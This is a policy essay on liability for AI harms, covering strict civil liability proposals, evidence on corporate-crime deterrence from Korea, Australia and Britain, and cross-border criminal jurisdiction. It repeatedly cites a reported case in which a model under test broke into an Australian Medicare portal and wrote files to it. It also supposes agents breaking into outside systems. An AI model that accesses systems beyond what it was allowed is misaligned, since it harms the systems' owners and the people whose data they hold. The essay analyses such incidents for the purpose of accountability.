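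A due-diligence defence should reduce both problems, because it makes the chance of conviction depend on how the executive behaves. If courts applied it well, the risk of conviction would fall mainly on reckless candidates. But a cautious candidate would still have to predict what precautions a court would accept as reasonable, so the clearer the standard of care, the more the defence would reassure her. Approval from an independent evaluator before a dangerous test would give her some certainty, but it should not guarantee acquittal, because companies would then look for the most lenient evaluator.

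No AI executive appears to have gone to prison over an unsafe system, so there is no direct evidence from the industry of how large either effect would be.

### Strict civil liability as an alternative

Many of these problems come from having to prove that a particular person was at fault. Under strict civil liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. It could conceivably cover advanced AI, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts are reluctant to add to the list, so supporters would probably need new legislation.

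In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, Weil, a law professor at Touro Law in New York, proposes making developers strictly liable for harm their systems cause. If an accident could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the disaster that did not happen. Weil wants this because nobody can sue after human extinction, and no company could pay for a million deaths.

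In his example, a system had a 0.01 per cent chance of killing a million people and a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second, with a world population of eight billion, to 8,000. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use (courts tend to use somewhat lower ones), the total is $81 billion. If the system had only a one in ten chance of causing a smaller accident and ending up in court, the award would have to be $810 billion for the developer to bear the full expected cost when it decided to deploy.

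The main advantage, in Weil's view, is that the government does not have to know how to make a model safe. A developer unsure about its model might wait six months for better safety tools, even if no rule required it to. Nobody would have to define reasonable care or find a guilty individual, and victims would receive compensation, which a prison sentence does not provide. A developer would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangers, because it would pay for the harm whether or not it had known of the risk.

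Existing American law restricts the punitive damages. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before awarding them, so evidence of what the company knew would matter again unless legislators changed that rule. The Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. If an accident caused $10 million of harm, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $90 million, about a thousandth of the $81 billion in the example.

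The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, proposes a simpler approach. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make developers strictly liable only for catastrophes. The bill sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over twelve months. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and powerful enough to cause such harm.

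Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted on its own. If several developers contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost. Any contract that made a customer cover the developer's liability would be void. Developers that published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by later versions that other people made.

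The Medicare intrusion fell far below the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have applied, although victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims. A developer could therefore have many near misses without facing strict liability under the bill. Weil's proposal does better here because it would charge a developer for the danger that a small accident revealed, but it also requires someone who has suffered a loss and can sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a person whose bank details are stolen may never learn that AI was involved, and that a lawsuit can take years or even decades.

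### When the damages exceed the company's assets

Both proposals are open to Coffee's "deterrence trap", because a developer cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and $10 billion in insurance, which Weil says is about as much cover as companies can currently buy. A disaster that kills 100,000 people would cause $1 trillion of harm at $10 million per life, but the victims could recover at most $60 billion. The developer would go bankrupt and lose its $50 billion whether 50,000 or 100,000 people died, so it has no financial reason to pay for a precaution that would only halve the deaths.

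Weil's punitive damages are meant to address uninsurable harms, but they have the same limit. This developer could not pay the $81 billion award in his example, let alone $810 billion. Weil would assume that insurers can cover relatively little unless developers prove they can buy more coverage. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists no duty to carry insurance.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability for radiation damage from an accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that this helps victims get compensation quickly but does nothing to limit the actual harm. Taxpayers or the victims themselves have to bear any loss above the cap.

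Prison does not depend on a company's assets, so an executive could serve a sentence even after the developer went bankrupt. But no sentence can be longer than a lifetime, whether the disaster kills a thousand people or a million. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over civil liability if they could have only one, partly because a company's assets limit what lawsuits can deter. They include criminal sanctions among the penalties that could enforce regulation in the worst cases. Under such rules, a court could convict an executive for ignoring an order to stop a dangerous test before the test had killed anyone or bankrupted the company.

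## Has the threat of prosecution changed executives' conduct in other industries?

Nobody can yet measure how AI executives respond to the threat of prison, but governments have made similar threats to polluters, price-fixers, employers and bankers. These cases are a favourable test of deterrence when the executive, the company and the harm were all in one country, because the authorities could arrest anyone they charged. If the threat made little difference in those cases, it would be unlikely to make more difference when executives make decisions abroad.

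### Reviews of corporate crime research

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed research on how well the law prevents corporate crime and found 265 eligible studies. They grouped the results by whether the authorities had passed a law, imposed punishments, regulated companies through inspections and similar measures, or combined several of these. They then averaged each group's results separately for each kind of data. Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

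Punishment had almost no correlation with less offending by individuals, averaging 0.029 across 11 studies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The margin of error ran from −0.08 to 0.14, so punishment could modestly deter offending or slightly increase it. The average for companies was a little higher, at 0.083 across ten studies, but its margin of error also included zero.

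Combined measures had the most consistent effect, with correlations of about 0.1 for both individuals and companies. Both averages were statistically significant but came from only five and six studies. The evidence on regulation was contradictory. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large reduction in offending, while 18 that measured correlations found a slight increase, which could have been chance.

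The review cannot isolate the effect of threatening executives with prison, because its category of punishments also includes fines and action against companies. Nearly half of the results concerned pollution, and only 7 per cent concerned workplace safety. The better-designed studies tended to find weaker effects, which suggests that some of the apparent deterrence had other causes. Studies based on self-reports also found more deterrence than those based on official records, but executives who say prison would stop them may act differently when a bonus is at stake.

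Two years later, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, analysed 80 results from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulation significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combined measures again worked for both companies and individuals. The researchers recommended regular inspections with some industry education or cooperation with the industry, backed by a mix of other interventions.

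Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the work as diligent but noted that the studies had limits for most of the tests. In an evidence map, the research organisation 3ie rates its confidence in the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues as "high" and in the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as "low", so the later, more optimistic findings deserve less weight.

Combining inspections with the threat of prosecution might work better because inspectors can find a breach before anyone gets hurt, and managers have more reason to listen to an inspector who can refer the case to a prosecutor. Without inspectors, prosecutors usually learn of a breach only after an accident.

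### South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act

South Korea offers a more direct test of personal liability. The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021, translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute) punishes business owners and "responsible managing officers" separately from corporations. Executives whose neglect of their safety duties causes a worker's death face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $670,000). The Act took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with 50 or more employees and for larger construction projects, and in January 2024 for workplaces with five to 49 employees. Workplaces with fewer than five remain exempt.

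In the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, Park, Woo and Lee used this staggered introduction to estimate the Act's early effect. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they took the change in accident rates at workplaces the Act covered from 2022 and subtracted the change at workplaces it did not yet cover. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession. In national statistics for 2017 to 2023, they found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths attributable to the Act.

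The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the Act. But smaller firms knew the Act would apply to them from 2024, and some may have improved early, which would hide part of its effect. The study also covers only the first two years of enforcement, when courts had sentenced very few people. Park and colleagues found a significant fall in occupational disease in construction. But many such diseases take years to develop, so such a quick fall may have more to do with changes in how workers claimed for them or how officials recorded them.

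The death counts are also hard to interpret. Deaths in the labour ministry's main count fell by 7 per cent in 2023, from 644 to 598, but the government declined to credit the Act, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. The rate of fatal accidents had already fallen from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, according to *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022). That is an average fall of about 6 per cent a year before the Act took effect. Kang's figures come from insurance records and aren't directly comparable with the ministry's count, but they suggest that a 7 per cent fall was not unusual. By 2025 the ministry's count had risen again to 605, according to Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026).

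Comparing workplaces of different sizes should help show whether the law has had an effect, since the smallest are exempt. The table uses ministry figures from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) and from Kyunghyang Shinmun, with some numbers calculated by subtraction. The ministry classifies construction sites partly by project value.

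| Employees | Covered by the Act | Deaths, Jan–Sep 2024 | Deaths, Jan–Sep 2025 | Deaths, Jan–Jun 2025 | Deaths, Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | Since 2022 | 194 | 182 | 111 | 107 |
| 5 to 49 | Since 2024 | 139 | 138 | 88 | 79 |
| Fewer than 5 | Exempt | 110 | 137 | 88 | 67 |

In 2025, deaths fell slightly at workplaces covered by the Act and rose by a quarter at exempt ones, which was encouraging for the Act's supporters. Park Kwi-cheon, a law professor at Ewha Womans University, told Korea JoongAng Daily that strong sanctions seemed to have reduced deaths at large companies, but penalties alone could not do the same at small ones. But in the first half of 2026, deaths fell most at the exempt workplaces, where the threat of prosecution under the Act cannot have been the direct cause. The ministry had been inspecting more small and high-risk workplaces since the second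 half of 2025, and it credited those inspections for a similar fall in the first quarter, according to The Korea Herald's *Workplace deaths hit record low in Q1, driven by small businesses* (2026).

Herald Business reports a more favourable comparison by the National Assembly Library, in which deaths at newly covered workplaces fell from an average of 371 a year before 2024 to 345 afterwards. But the library's figure of 59 deaths for early 2026 matches the ministry's total for all workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, so the library seems to have counted the exempt workplaces too.

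Over the first nine months of 2026, 366 workers died, 20 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to Segye Ilbo's *산재 사망 첫 300명대… 강력규제 통했나*. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, and the Act's coverage can't explain the timing because it had not changed since 2024. Inspections might explain it, or the Act may have begun to look like a real threat, since the number of people indicted under it rose from 12 in 2022 to 185 in 2025.

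A third explanation is a slump in construction, the most dangerous industry. Building starts fell by about 24 per cent in 2023 and 6 per cent in 2024, BizHankook reported, and fewer people working on scaffolding means fewer falls. The ministry replies that deaths rose in 2025 even though the slump had begun, and that the workforce shrank by only 4 or 5 per cent while the number of sites grew, according to Segye Ilbo. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that the slump explains everything, but it doesn't separate the effect of the Act from that of the inspections.

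### Did Korean executives behave differently?

Few executives have gone to prison under the Act. In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service published a survey of all 1,252 cases so far, which Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* summarises. Investigators were still working on 73 per cent. Courts had acquitted 10.7 per cent of defendants, more than three times the usual rate for criminal cases, and 85.7 per cent of sentences were suspended, so those defendants stayed out of prison unless they offended again. The average fine was 72.8 million won, or about $49,000.

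These figures may understate how harshly courts treat the worst cases. A lawyer quoted in Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences* said that serious cases generally take longer to try, so prison terms would be rare at first. In April 2024 a court in Ulsan gave a chief executive two years in prison, the heaviest sentence in the first 15 rulings, according to Daeryun Law's *Analysis of the judgment of a business owner*.

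The Act also punishes executives only after a serious accident. In a 2023 briefing KCTU, a trade union federation that supports the law, put the chance of a fatal accident at a small or medium-sized firm at between 0.01 and 0.3 per cent. If the highest figure is an annual risk, every fatal accident leads to a one-year sentence, and courts suspend six out of seven sentences, an executive at such a firm has about a one in 2,300 chance of going to prison each year. The expected sanction is less than four hours in prison per year. The chief executive of a large construction company has much more to fear, because the company has many more accidents. The calculation also leaves out the investigation and the disgrace, which any executive would dread.

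Companies did respond to the law. Choi's *One Year Since Implementation* reports a survey in which the share of companies able to meet the Act's requirements rose from 31 to 61 per cent, although four in ten still did not understand it. But some of the response was paperwork, and Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* describes staff producing records to protect the chief executive in court. Good records can be a sign of good safety management or a substitute for it, and asking companies whether they are ready for the law does not reveal which.

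*Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) uses game theory to show that making executives more liable does not guarantee fewer accidents, because the result depends on how much control they have over their workers. An AI executive has full control over whether a test goes ahead, but much less over what hundreds of agents do once it has started. On this reasoning, liability for approving a test should change executives' behaviour more than liability for what the agents then do.

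South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, now doubts that punishment after the event has much effect. Segye Ilbo reported that he told his cabinet the state should instead impose tough preventive sanctions, and that companies should lose more than they gain by neglecting safety. A new law will let the government take up to 5 per cent of a company's operating profit if three or more of its workers die in a year. That penalty falls on the company, and no executive can go to prison under it. Another law, in force from 8 December 2026, lets local governments carry out some of the labour ministry's inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Labor minister urges tougher action on industrial accidents* (2026).

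### Workplace manslaughter in Australia

Most Australian states and territories have made it a specific crime to cause a worker's death through gross negligence. Queensland introduced its offence in 2017. The first company convicted there, Brisbane Auto Recycling, was fined A$3 million in 2020 after a forklift crushed a worker. Its two directors pleaded guilty to a lesser offence of reckless conduct and received suspended sentences. In 2022 a Queensland court convicted Jeffrey Owen, who ran a small repair business, after a generator fell from a forklift he was operating and killed a man. He was sentenced to five years in prison, suspended after 18 months.

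These defendants ran small businesses and were close to the work that killed someone. Owen was driving the forklift himself, so the prosecution did not have to trace a decision through layers of management, as it would have to with the head of an AI developer.

Because the states acted at different times, researchers could in principle compare them, as Park and colleagues did with Korean firms. But workplace deaths are few, so chance has a large effect on each year's total. In a state that averages 40 deaths a year, the number would usually fall anywhere between about 28 and 52 by chance alone. A law that prevented six deaths a year would be a considerable success, but it could take many years of data to detect the effect.

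### British bankers

After the 2008 financial crisis, the British parliament made it a crime for a senior manager to cause their bank to fail through a reckless decision. The offence is in section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* and carries up to seven years in prison. Doyle notes in *The Reckless Senior Banker* that it came into force on 7 March 2016, too late to be used against anyone for their part in the crisis.

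Prosecutors must prove that the manager took or agreed to the decision, or failed to take steps to prevent it, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. They must also prove that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected, and that the decision did cause the failure. City A.M.'s *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called the offence an "unworkable paper tiger" on the day it took effect.

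Nobody appears to have faced charges under section 36, but this doesn't show whether the law works, because several explanations fit equally well. Bankers may have become more careful. The offence also applies only if a bank fails, and few British banks have failed since 2016, partly because regulators also made them hold more capital. Or prosecutors may find the offence too difficult to prove. A paper on the website of the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, cites the head of the Serious Fraud Office as saying that the trail of incriminating emails tends to stop at middle management.

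There is somewhat more evidence on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began on the same day. It requires banks to record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, and it allows regulators to fine those managers or ban them from the industry. Because these penalties are not criminal, the evidence can show the effect of personal accountability but not of criminal liability.

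The Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that about 95 per cent of the 120 firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the sample was less than a tenth of the 1,500 institutions covered. The firms were also answering their own regulator, and few would want to say that its flagship policy had made no difference. Freshfields' *UK Finance report on the impact of the Senior Managers and Certification* says that a separate study by UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, also found that most of the bank staff it consulted had seen meaningful change. Neither study compared banks under the regime with similar firms outside it.

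Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) adds that the regulator saw the regime mainly as a tool for supervising banks, and acknowledged how long it takes to bring cases against individuals. If managers did change their behaviour, it was probably because they knew a supervisor would question them by name about their area of responsibility. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that the evaluation also found the regime had unintentionally reduced diversity among recruits. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025), the British government proposed to make the regime less burdensome while keeping its overall effect.

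### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research, mostly on ordinary crime, and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that making long sentences longer prevents much crime. Real offenders therefore seem to depart from the formula for the expected sanction, in which certainty and severity count equally.

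According to Nagin, the evidence that certainty deters is strongest for the chance of being caught, for instance because police officers are visibly present. It is weaker for the chance of going to prison once caught. For a company, the nearest equivalent of a police officer on the street is an inspector who may arrive at any time and look at the records.

Executives have lawyers to explain the maximum sentence, and more time to think about it than someone who commits an assault in a street fight. They also have more to lose, so a short sentence may frighten them as much as a long one. These differences could make them more or less responsive to severity than the offenders Nagin describes. Research on corporate crime is too limited to show which, but it mostly favours certainty of punishment over severity. Schell-Busey and colleagues found more support for inspections than for punishment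 alone, and South Korea's largest recorded fall in deaths came after inspections and indictments had increased, with no change in the maximum sentence.

For AI, this suggests that a government with a limited budget should hire inspectors before it lengthens prison sentences. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI knew about the intrusion for 84 days. A manager who expected outsiders to take that long to learn of another intrusion would have had little reason to care about the length of the sentence.

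### What carries over to AI

Workplace accidents and pollution violations happen often enough to count and compare. South Korea has hundreds of workplace deaths a year, and researchers still disagree about whether its law has reduced them. A single disaster can still distort the figures. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that deaths at Korean factories with 50 or more employees doubled in the first half of 2026, from 28 to 57, but that one fire at a car-parts plant in Daejeon killed 14 of the 57.

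An AI catastrophe that killed thousands of people would be much rarer, and none has happened so far. Suppose that the annual chance of one is 2 per cent, and that threatening executives with prison cuts it to 1 per cent. That would be an enormous benefit, but the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from 82 to 90 per cent. Because such a decade would be likely with or without the law, a government could learn almost nothing from it about whether the law had worked.

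Smaller incidents are more common, but the law may change how many are reported. If developers' agents broke into 100 outside systems a year, companies might report 20 of the intrusions. If a new law then cut intrusions to 50 but persuaded companies to report 40, the official count would double even though the number of intrusions had halved. If fear of prosecution instead made executives report less, the count could fall even though the law had failed to reduce intrusions. Korean researchers can at least rely on the count of deaths, which are difficult to hide. A company can easily miss an intrusion that copies a few files, and can conceal one even more easily.

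Governments could avoid some of these problems by measuring what executives do before anything goes wrong. Inspectors could check a random sample of high-risk tests each year and record how many had a working barrier between the model and the internet, how many had live monitoring, and how often a manager had overruled a safety objection. Because the inspectors would choose the sample, the results would not depend on what companies decided to report. If inspections began a year or two before a criminal offence took effect, researchers could compare the results before and after. They would still need a comparison group of developers outside the law's reach, and they might not find one because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

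## Can one country's criminal law apply to a decision taken in another?

An Australian prosecutor would have to consider whether Australian law applied to a manager in San Francisco. That question rarely arises when South Korean prosecutors pursue the head of a Korean company whose workers died in Korea. A parliament can word an offence as broadly as it likes, but international law expects a state to have a genuine connection with the conduct it punishes. Courts may also read a statute narrowly when the conduct took place abroad. Even if the law applies, the police may have no way to arrest the manager.

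### Which connections count

Territory is the least controversial connection. A state may punish what people do on its soil, whatever their nationality, so the United States could punish a decision made in California even if all the harm occurred in Australia. States also generally accept that when an offence begins in one country and ends in another, both may prosecute. If someone fires a gun across a border and kills a person on the other side, either country can try the shooter.

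The best-known case on offences that span two countries arose in 1926, when a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship at sea and eight Turkish people died. Turkey convicted the French officer of the watch of manslaughter, and France objected that he had been on a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice split six to six in 1927, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court treated the negligence on one ship and the deaths on the other as inseparable parts of a single offence. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions, but the reasoning still supports prosecution in the country where the harm occurs.

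Governments disagree more about effects that are remote or purely economic. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the US Supreme Court held that an American state could punish someone for acts committed outside its borders if they were intended to cause harm within the state and did so. In 1997, a federal appeals court allowed the criminal prosecution of a Japanese company, Nippon Paper, over an alleged agreement made in Japan to raise the price of fax paper in North America. The Japanese government argued against the prosecution, and a judge later acquitted the company. In both cases, prosecutors alleged that the accused meant to affect the place prosecuting them. A developer whose model gets into a foreign server usually doesn't intend to affect that country, so a claim based on effects alone would be weaker.

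A state may also punish its own citizens for what they do abroad. Few governments object to this, but it helps Australia only if the executive is Australian.

Jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality has been more contentious. In 1886 the United States protested when Mexico jailed an American editor for libelling a Mexican in a Texas newspaper. Many states now accept this ground for terrorism and some other serious violence. Australia, for example, makes it a crime to murder an Australian citizen or resident abroad (University of Nottingham, *Passive personality jurisdiction*). This ground is harder to justify for safety offences, because a developer cannot know the nationality of everyone its model might harm.

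Finally, a state may apply its criminal law to people abroad who threaten its vital interests by spying on it, counterfeiting its money or forging its passports. States accept this principle but dispute how far it extends. It would probably cover an attack that disabled Australia's defence networks, but probably not the copying of aggregate Medicare statistics, even though the server belonged to a government agency.

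### Australia's rules

Part 2.7 of Australia's Criminal Code (*Criminal Code Act 1995*, Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) contains a standard rule and four extended categories of jurisdiction, and Parliament can choose which applies to each offence. According to the Attorney-General's Department's guide for lawyers, *Part 2.7 Geographical jurisdiction*, the choice depends on the purpose of the offence and on international law, practice and comity (the respect that states show for each other's laws).

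| Rule | When it covers conduct wholly outside Australia | Who can use the foreign-law defence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (s 14.1) | A result that forms part of the offence occurs in Australia | Anyone |
| Category A (s 15.1) | As above, or the accused is an Australian citizen or company | Anyone except Australian citizens and companies |
| Category B (s 15.2) | As in Category A, or the accused lives in Australia | Anyone except Australian citizens and companies |
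| Category C (s 15.3) | Always | Anyone except Australian citizens and companies |
| Category D (s 15.4) | Always | Nobody |

Under the foreign-law defence, a person is not guilty if they acted wholly in a foreign country that has no corresponding offence. The defence is not available under Category D, which applies to genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, as the University of Nottingham's *Universal jurisdiction* shows.

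Separate rules in sections 14.1 and 15.1 cover attempts, conspiracies and other involvement in an offence. An executive could therefore be guilty under Australian law of conspiring to hack a server in Sydney, even if the whole conspiracy took place in California.

### Applying the rules to the Medicare case

Section 476.3 of the Code places computer offences in Category A (*Criminal Code Act 1995*, Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The most relevant is section 478.1, which punishes unauthorised access to restricted data with up to two years in prison. The version published in March 2026, three months before OpenAI's model broke into the Medicare portal, has the same wording (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026).

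A person "causes" unauthorised access under the Code if their conduct substantially contributes to it. A manager who approved the test and let the model use the internet may well have contributed substantially. The access is part of the offence, and it happened on an Australian agency's server, which was presumably in Australia. That would satisfy the territorial test even if the manager had never left California.

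Prosecutors might also be able to show that the manager acted partly in Australia. Under section 16.2 of the Code, a person is treated as doing so if they send an electronic communication from abroad to a point in Australia, or cause one to be sent. The model's requests to the portal went from OpenAI's systems to an Australian server, so a court would have to decide whether a manager who approved the test had caused them to be sent.

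The answer would affect who has to agree to the prosecution. If a foreigner's conduct took place wholly in a foreign country, section 16.1 requires the Attorney-General's written consent before proceedings begin, although police may arrest and charge the person first. The Attorney-General would then have to consider how the prosecution might affect relations with the United States. But if the manager had caused the requests to be sent, the conduct would not be wholly foreign, as the Attorney-General's Department explains in *16.2 When conduct taken to occur partly in Australia*. The prosecution would then not need consent under section 16.1, and the manager could not use the foreign-law defence.

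That defence would probably fail anyway, because American law also prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The Attorney-General's Department's *14.1 Standard geographical jurisdiction* explains that a corresponding offence must be of the same kind but need not be identical.

Prosecutors could establish territorial jurisdiction and still lose the case, because section 478.1 requires them to prove that the manager intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A manager who had seen the same model break into a website on every earlier run might have had that awareness. One who thought a break-in was only possible would at most have been reckless, which is not enough for this offence.

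A more serious offence, in section 477.2, carries up to ten years in prison for unauthorised changes to data. It could be relevant because the model wrote files to the Medicare server, and the Code counts adding data as a change. The prosecution need only prove recklessness about whether the change would impair the data or access to it, but it must still prove that the accused knew the change was unauthorised. The lawyer Blaine Hattie described this difficulty to Information Age, and it would remain if the server or the manager were moved to another country.

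It might be easier to prove that OpenAI was at fault as a company. Under section 12.3, a company can have the necessary intention or knowledge if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors would still have to attribute the model's conduct to the company. Section 12.2 refers to the acts of employees, agents and officers, and a court might not accept that an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense.

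Category A also leaves a gap. Suppose an American developer's agents broke into a server in Singapore that held the medical records of a million Australians. If the executive was American, the Australian computer offences would not apply, because none of the conduct, the access or the accused would be connected with Australia. Parliament has used broader grounds for other offences, such as international terrorist bombing, which can cover attacks on Australian citizens or on Australian government buildings abroad.

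### Would the rules cover new AI offences?

The foreign-law defence could be a much greater obstacle to prosecuting the offences Australia is now considering. Hacking is a crime in both Australia and the United States, but running a dangerous AI test without adequate safeguards is not a specific crime in California. If Australia made it an offence for an executive to approve a high-risk test without live monitoring, an American who approved such a test in San Francisco could argue that California had no corresponding offence. If a court agreed, and found that the conduct had taken place wholly in California, the defence would succeed under every rule except Category D.

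An offence that punishes danger alone might not cover a test run abroad. Under the standard rule, which applies automatically to new offences, harm in Australia gives Australian courts jurisdiction only if harm is an element of the offence. If parliament punished the dangerous test whether or not anyone was hurt, a test in California could fall outside the law even if it disabled a hospital in Melbourne. Prosecutors would have to rely on section 16.2 and argue that the agents' communications had brought the conduct partly into Australia.

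Category D would solve both problems, but it would put unsafe AI testing under the same jurisdictional rule as genocide. It would also cover a test in California that had no connection with Australia, and the American government could reasonably object to that. It would be better to make harm, or a serious danger of harm, in Australia an element of the offence, and to exclude the foreign-law defence expressly.

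### The American presumption and Lawrence Hoskins

American courts presume that a federal statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has clearly indicated that it does. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court said that a court should first look for that indication and, if it finds none, ask whether the conduct Congress was mainly concerned with took place in the United States.

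The presumption would hardly matter if American prosecutors wanted to charge someone over the Medicare intrusion, because the decisions were presumably made in California. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also expressly covers some computers outside the United States. In *United States v. Ivanov* (2001), a federal court applied the act to a man in Russia accused of hacking a company in Connecticut.

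The presumption matters more when Congress has listed the people a law applies to. Lawrence Hoskins, a British citizen, worked in Paris for the French engineering group Alstom. American prosecutors accused him of helping arrange bribes for Indonesian officials to win a $118 million power-station contract. Alstom's American subsidiary had hired the consultants who allegedly passed on the money.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act covers American companies and citizens, companies with securities listed in the United States, and the officers, employees and agents of those companies. It also covers anyone who takes a step towards a bribe while in the United States. Hoskins did not work for the American subsidiary and had not travelled to the United States during the alleged scheme, so prosecutors charged him with conspiring with people the Act did cover, and with helping them.

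In 2018 the federal appeals court in New York rejected that approach. It held that Congress had chosen the classes of people who could be guilty, and that prosecutors could not use conspiracy or complicity to add a foreigner who belonged to none of them. It relied partly on the presumption against applying statutes abroad. Prosecutors could still try to prove that Hoskins was an agent of the American subsidiary, and in 2019 a jury convicted him on that basis. The trial judge overturned the bribery convictions, and in 2022 the appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one. It found that the evidence did not show that the subsidiary had controlled what Hoskins did.

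His money-laundering convictions stood because that statute expressly applies to foreigners if part of the conduct takes place in the United States, and some of the payments had come from American bank accounts. Prosecutors had used two statutes against him over the same scheme, and the outcome under each depended on how Congress had defined who could commit the offence.

A badly drafted AI law could fail in the same way. Suppose Congress made it a crime for officers, employees and agents of an American developer to release a model without a required safety test, and an executive at the developer's foreign parent company ordered the developer to skip the test. That executive is not an officer or employee of the developer, and it would be hard to call them its agent, since they give it orders and do not take any from it. The law would apply to the manager who obeyed but might not to the executive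 who made the decision.

To avoid this, the statute would have to cover anyone who makes or directs the decision, including people at a parent company abroad. Congress has named foreign decision-makers in other laws. Since 2023 it has been a federal crime for a foreign official to demand a bribe from an American company, which the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act had not covered.

### Where does a failure to act happen?

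Cases about executives often concern something they did not do. Suppose an executive in California never orders live monitoring for a test of AI agents, and the agents then damage a hospital's computers in Australia. The damage clearly occurred in Australia, but it is not obvious where the executive's failure to order monitoring occurred.

Under existing Australian law, a prosecutor would have to base the case on a positive act, in this case the executive's approval of an unmonitored test. The Attorney-General's Department's *4.3 Omissions* states that nobody can commit the Code's computer offences by omission. An omission can be part of a federal offence only if the offence provides for this, expressly or by implication, and an implied provision requires a duty under federal law. American criminal law can be broader. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, the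 duty can come from tort or contract law, according to *§ 9.08 Omissions* (2022), part of the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law*.

If parliament required executives to install monitoring, however, failing to do so could be the offence. Part 2.7 of the Code has no specific rule about where an omission takes place, and at least three answers are possible.

One possible answer is that a failure to act takes place wherever the executive was at the time. This is simple if the executive spent the whole period in an office in San Francisco. But a failure can last for weeks, during which the executive might visit the UK, Japan and Mexico, and it would be odd if the applicable law changed at each border. This answer would also let a company choose which law applies by moving the person responsible to a country with weak rules.

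Another answer is that the offence happens where the executive should have acted. The US Supreme Court used this approach in *Johnston v. United States* (1956), when it held that conscientious objectors who had not reported for civilian work in hospitals had to be tried in the district where they should have reported. That case was about which American court should hear a trial, but the reasoning would work well for a duty to report incidents. If Australian law required a developer to notify a regulator in Canberra within 72 hours, a failure to do so would happen in Canberra, where the notice was due.

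It works less well for safeguards. An executive in California would order the monitoring, and engineers would install it on computers there or in another American state, so the omission would still take place in the United States. Australia could reply that the duty was owed to Australians, but that assumes Australia can impose the duty on someone in California, which is the point in dispute. If such a duty were enough, any country could give itself jurisdiction over any executive in the world by passing a law that imposed one.

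The third answer is the place where the harm occurs. This fits the *Lotus* case, in which the officer's fault was careless navigation on one ship and the deaths occurred on another. It also gives jurisdiction to the country with the strongest interest in punishing the offence. But one faulty test could damage computers in 60 countries, and each country could then prosecute the same person for the same omission. This answer also doesn't cover near misses, because they cause no harm.

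Under section 9 of Germany's criminal code, an offence of omission takes place both where the person should have acted and where the resulting harm occurs, if that harm is part of the offence. Australia could adopt a similar rule. Its courts can already rely on harm in Australia when the harm is an element of the offence, without deciding where the omission happened. They would still have to decide where it happened when considering the Attorney-General's consent or the foreign-law defence, because both depend on whether the conduct took place wholly abroad.

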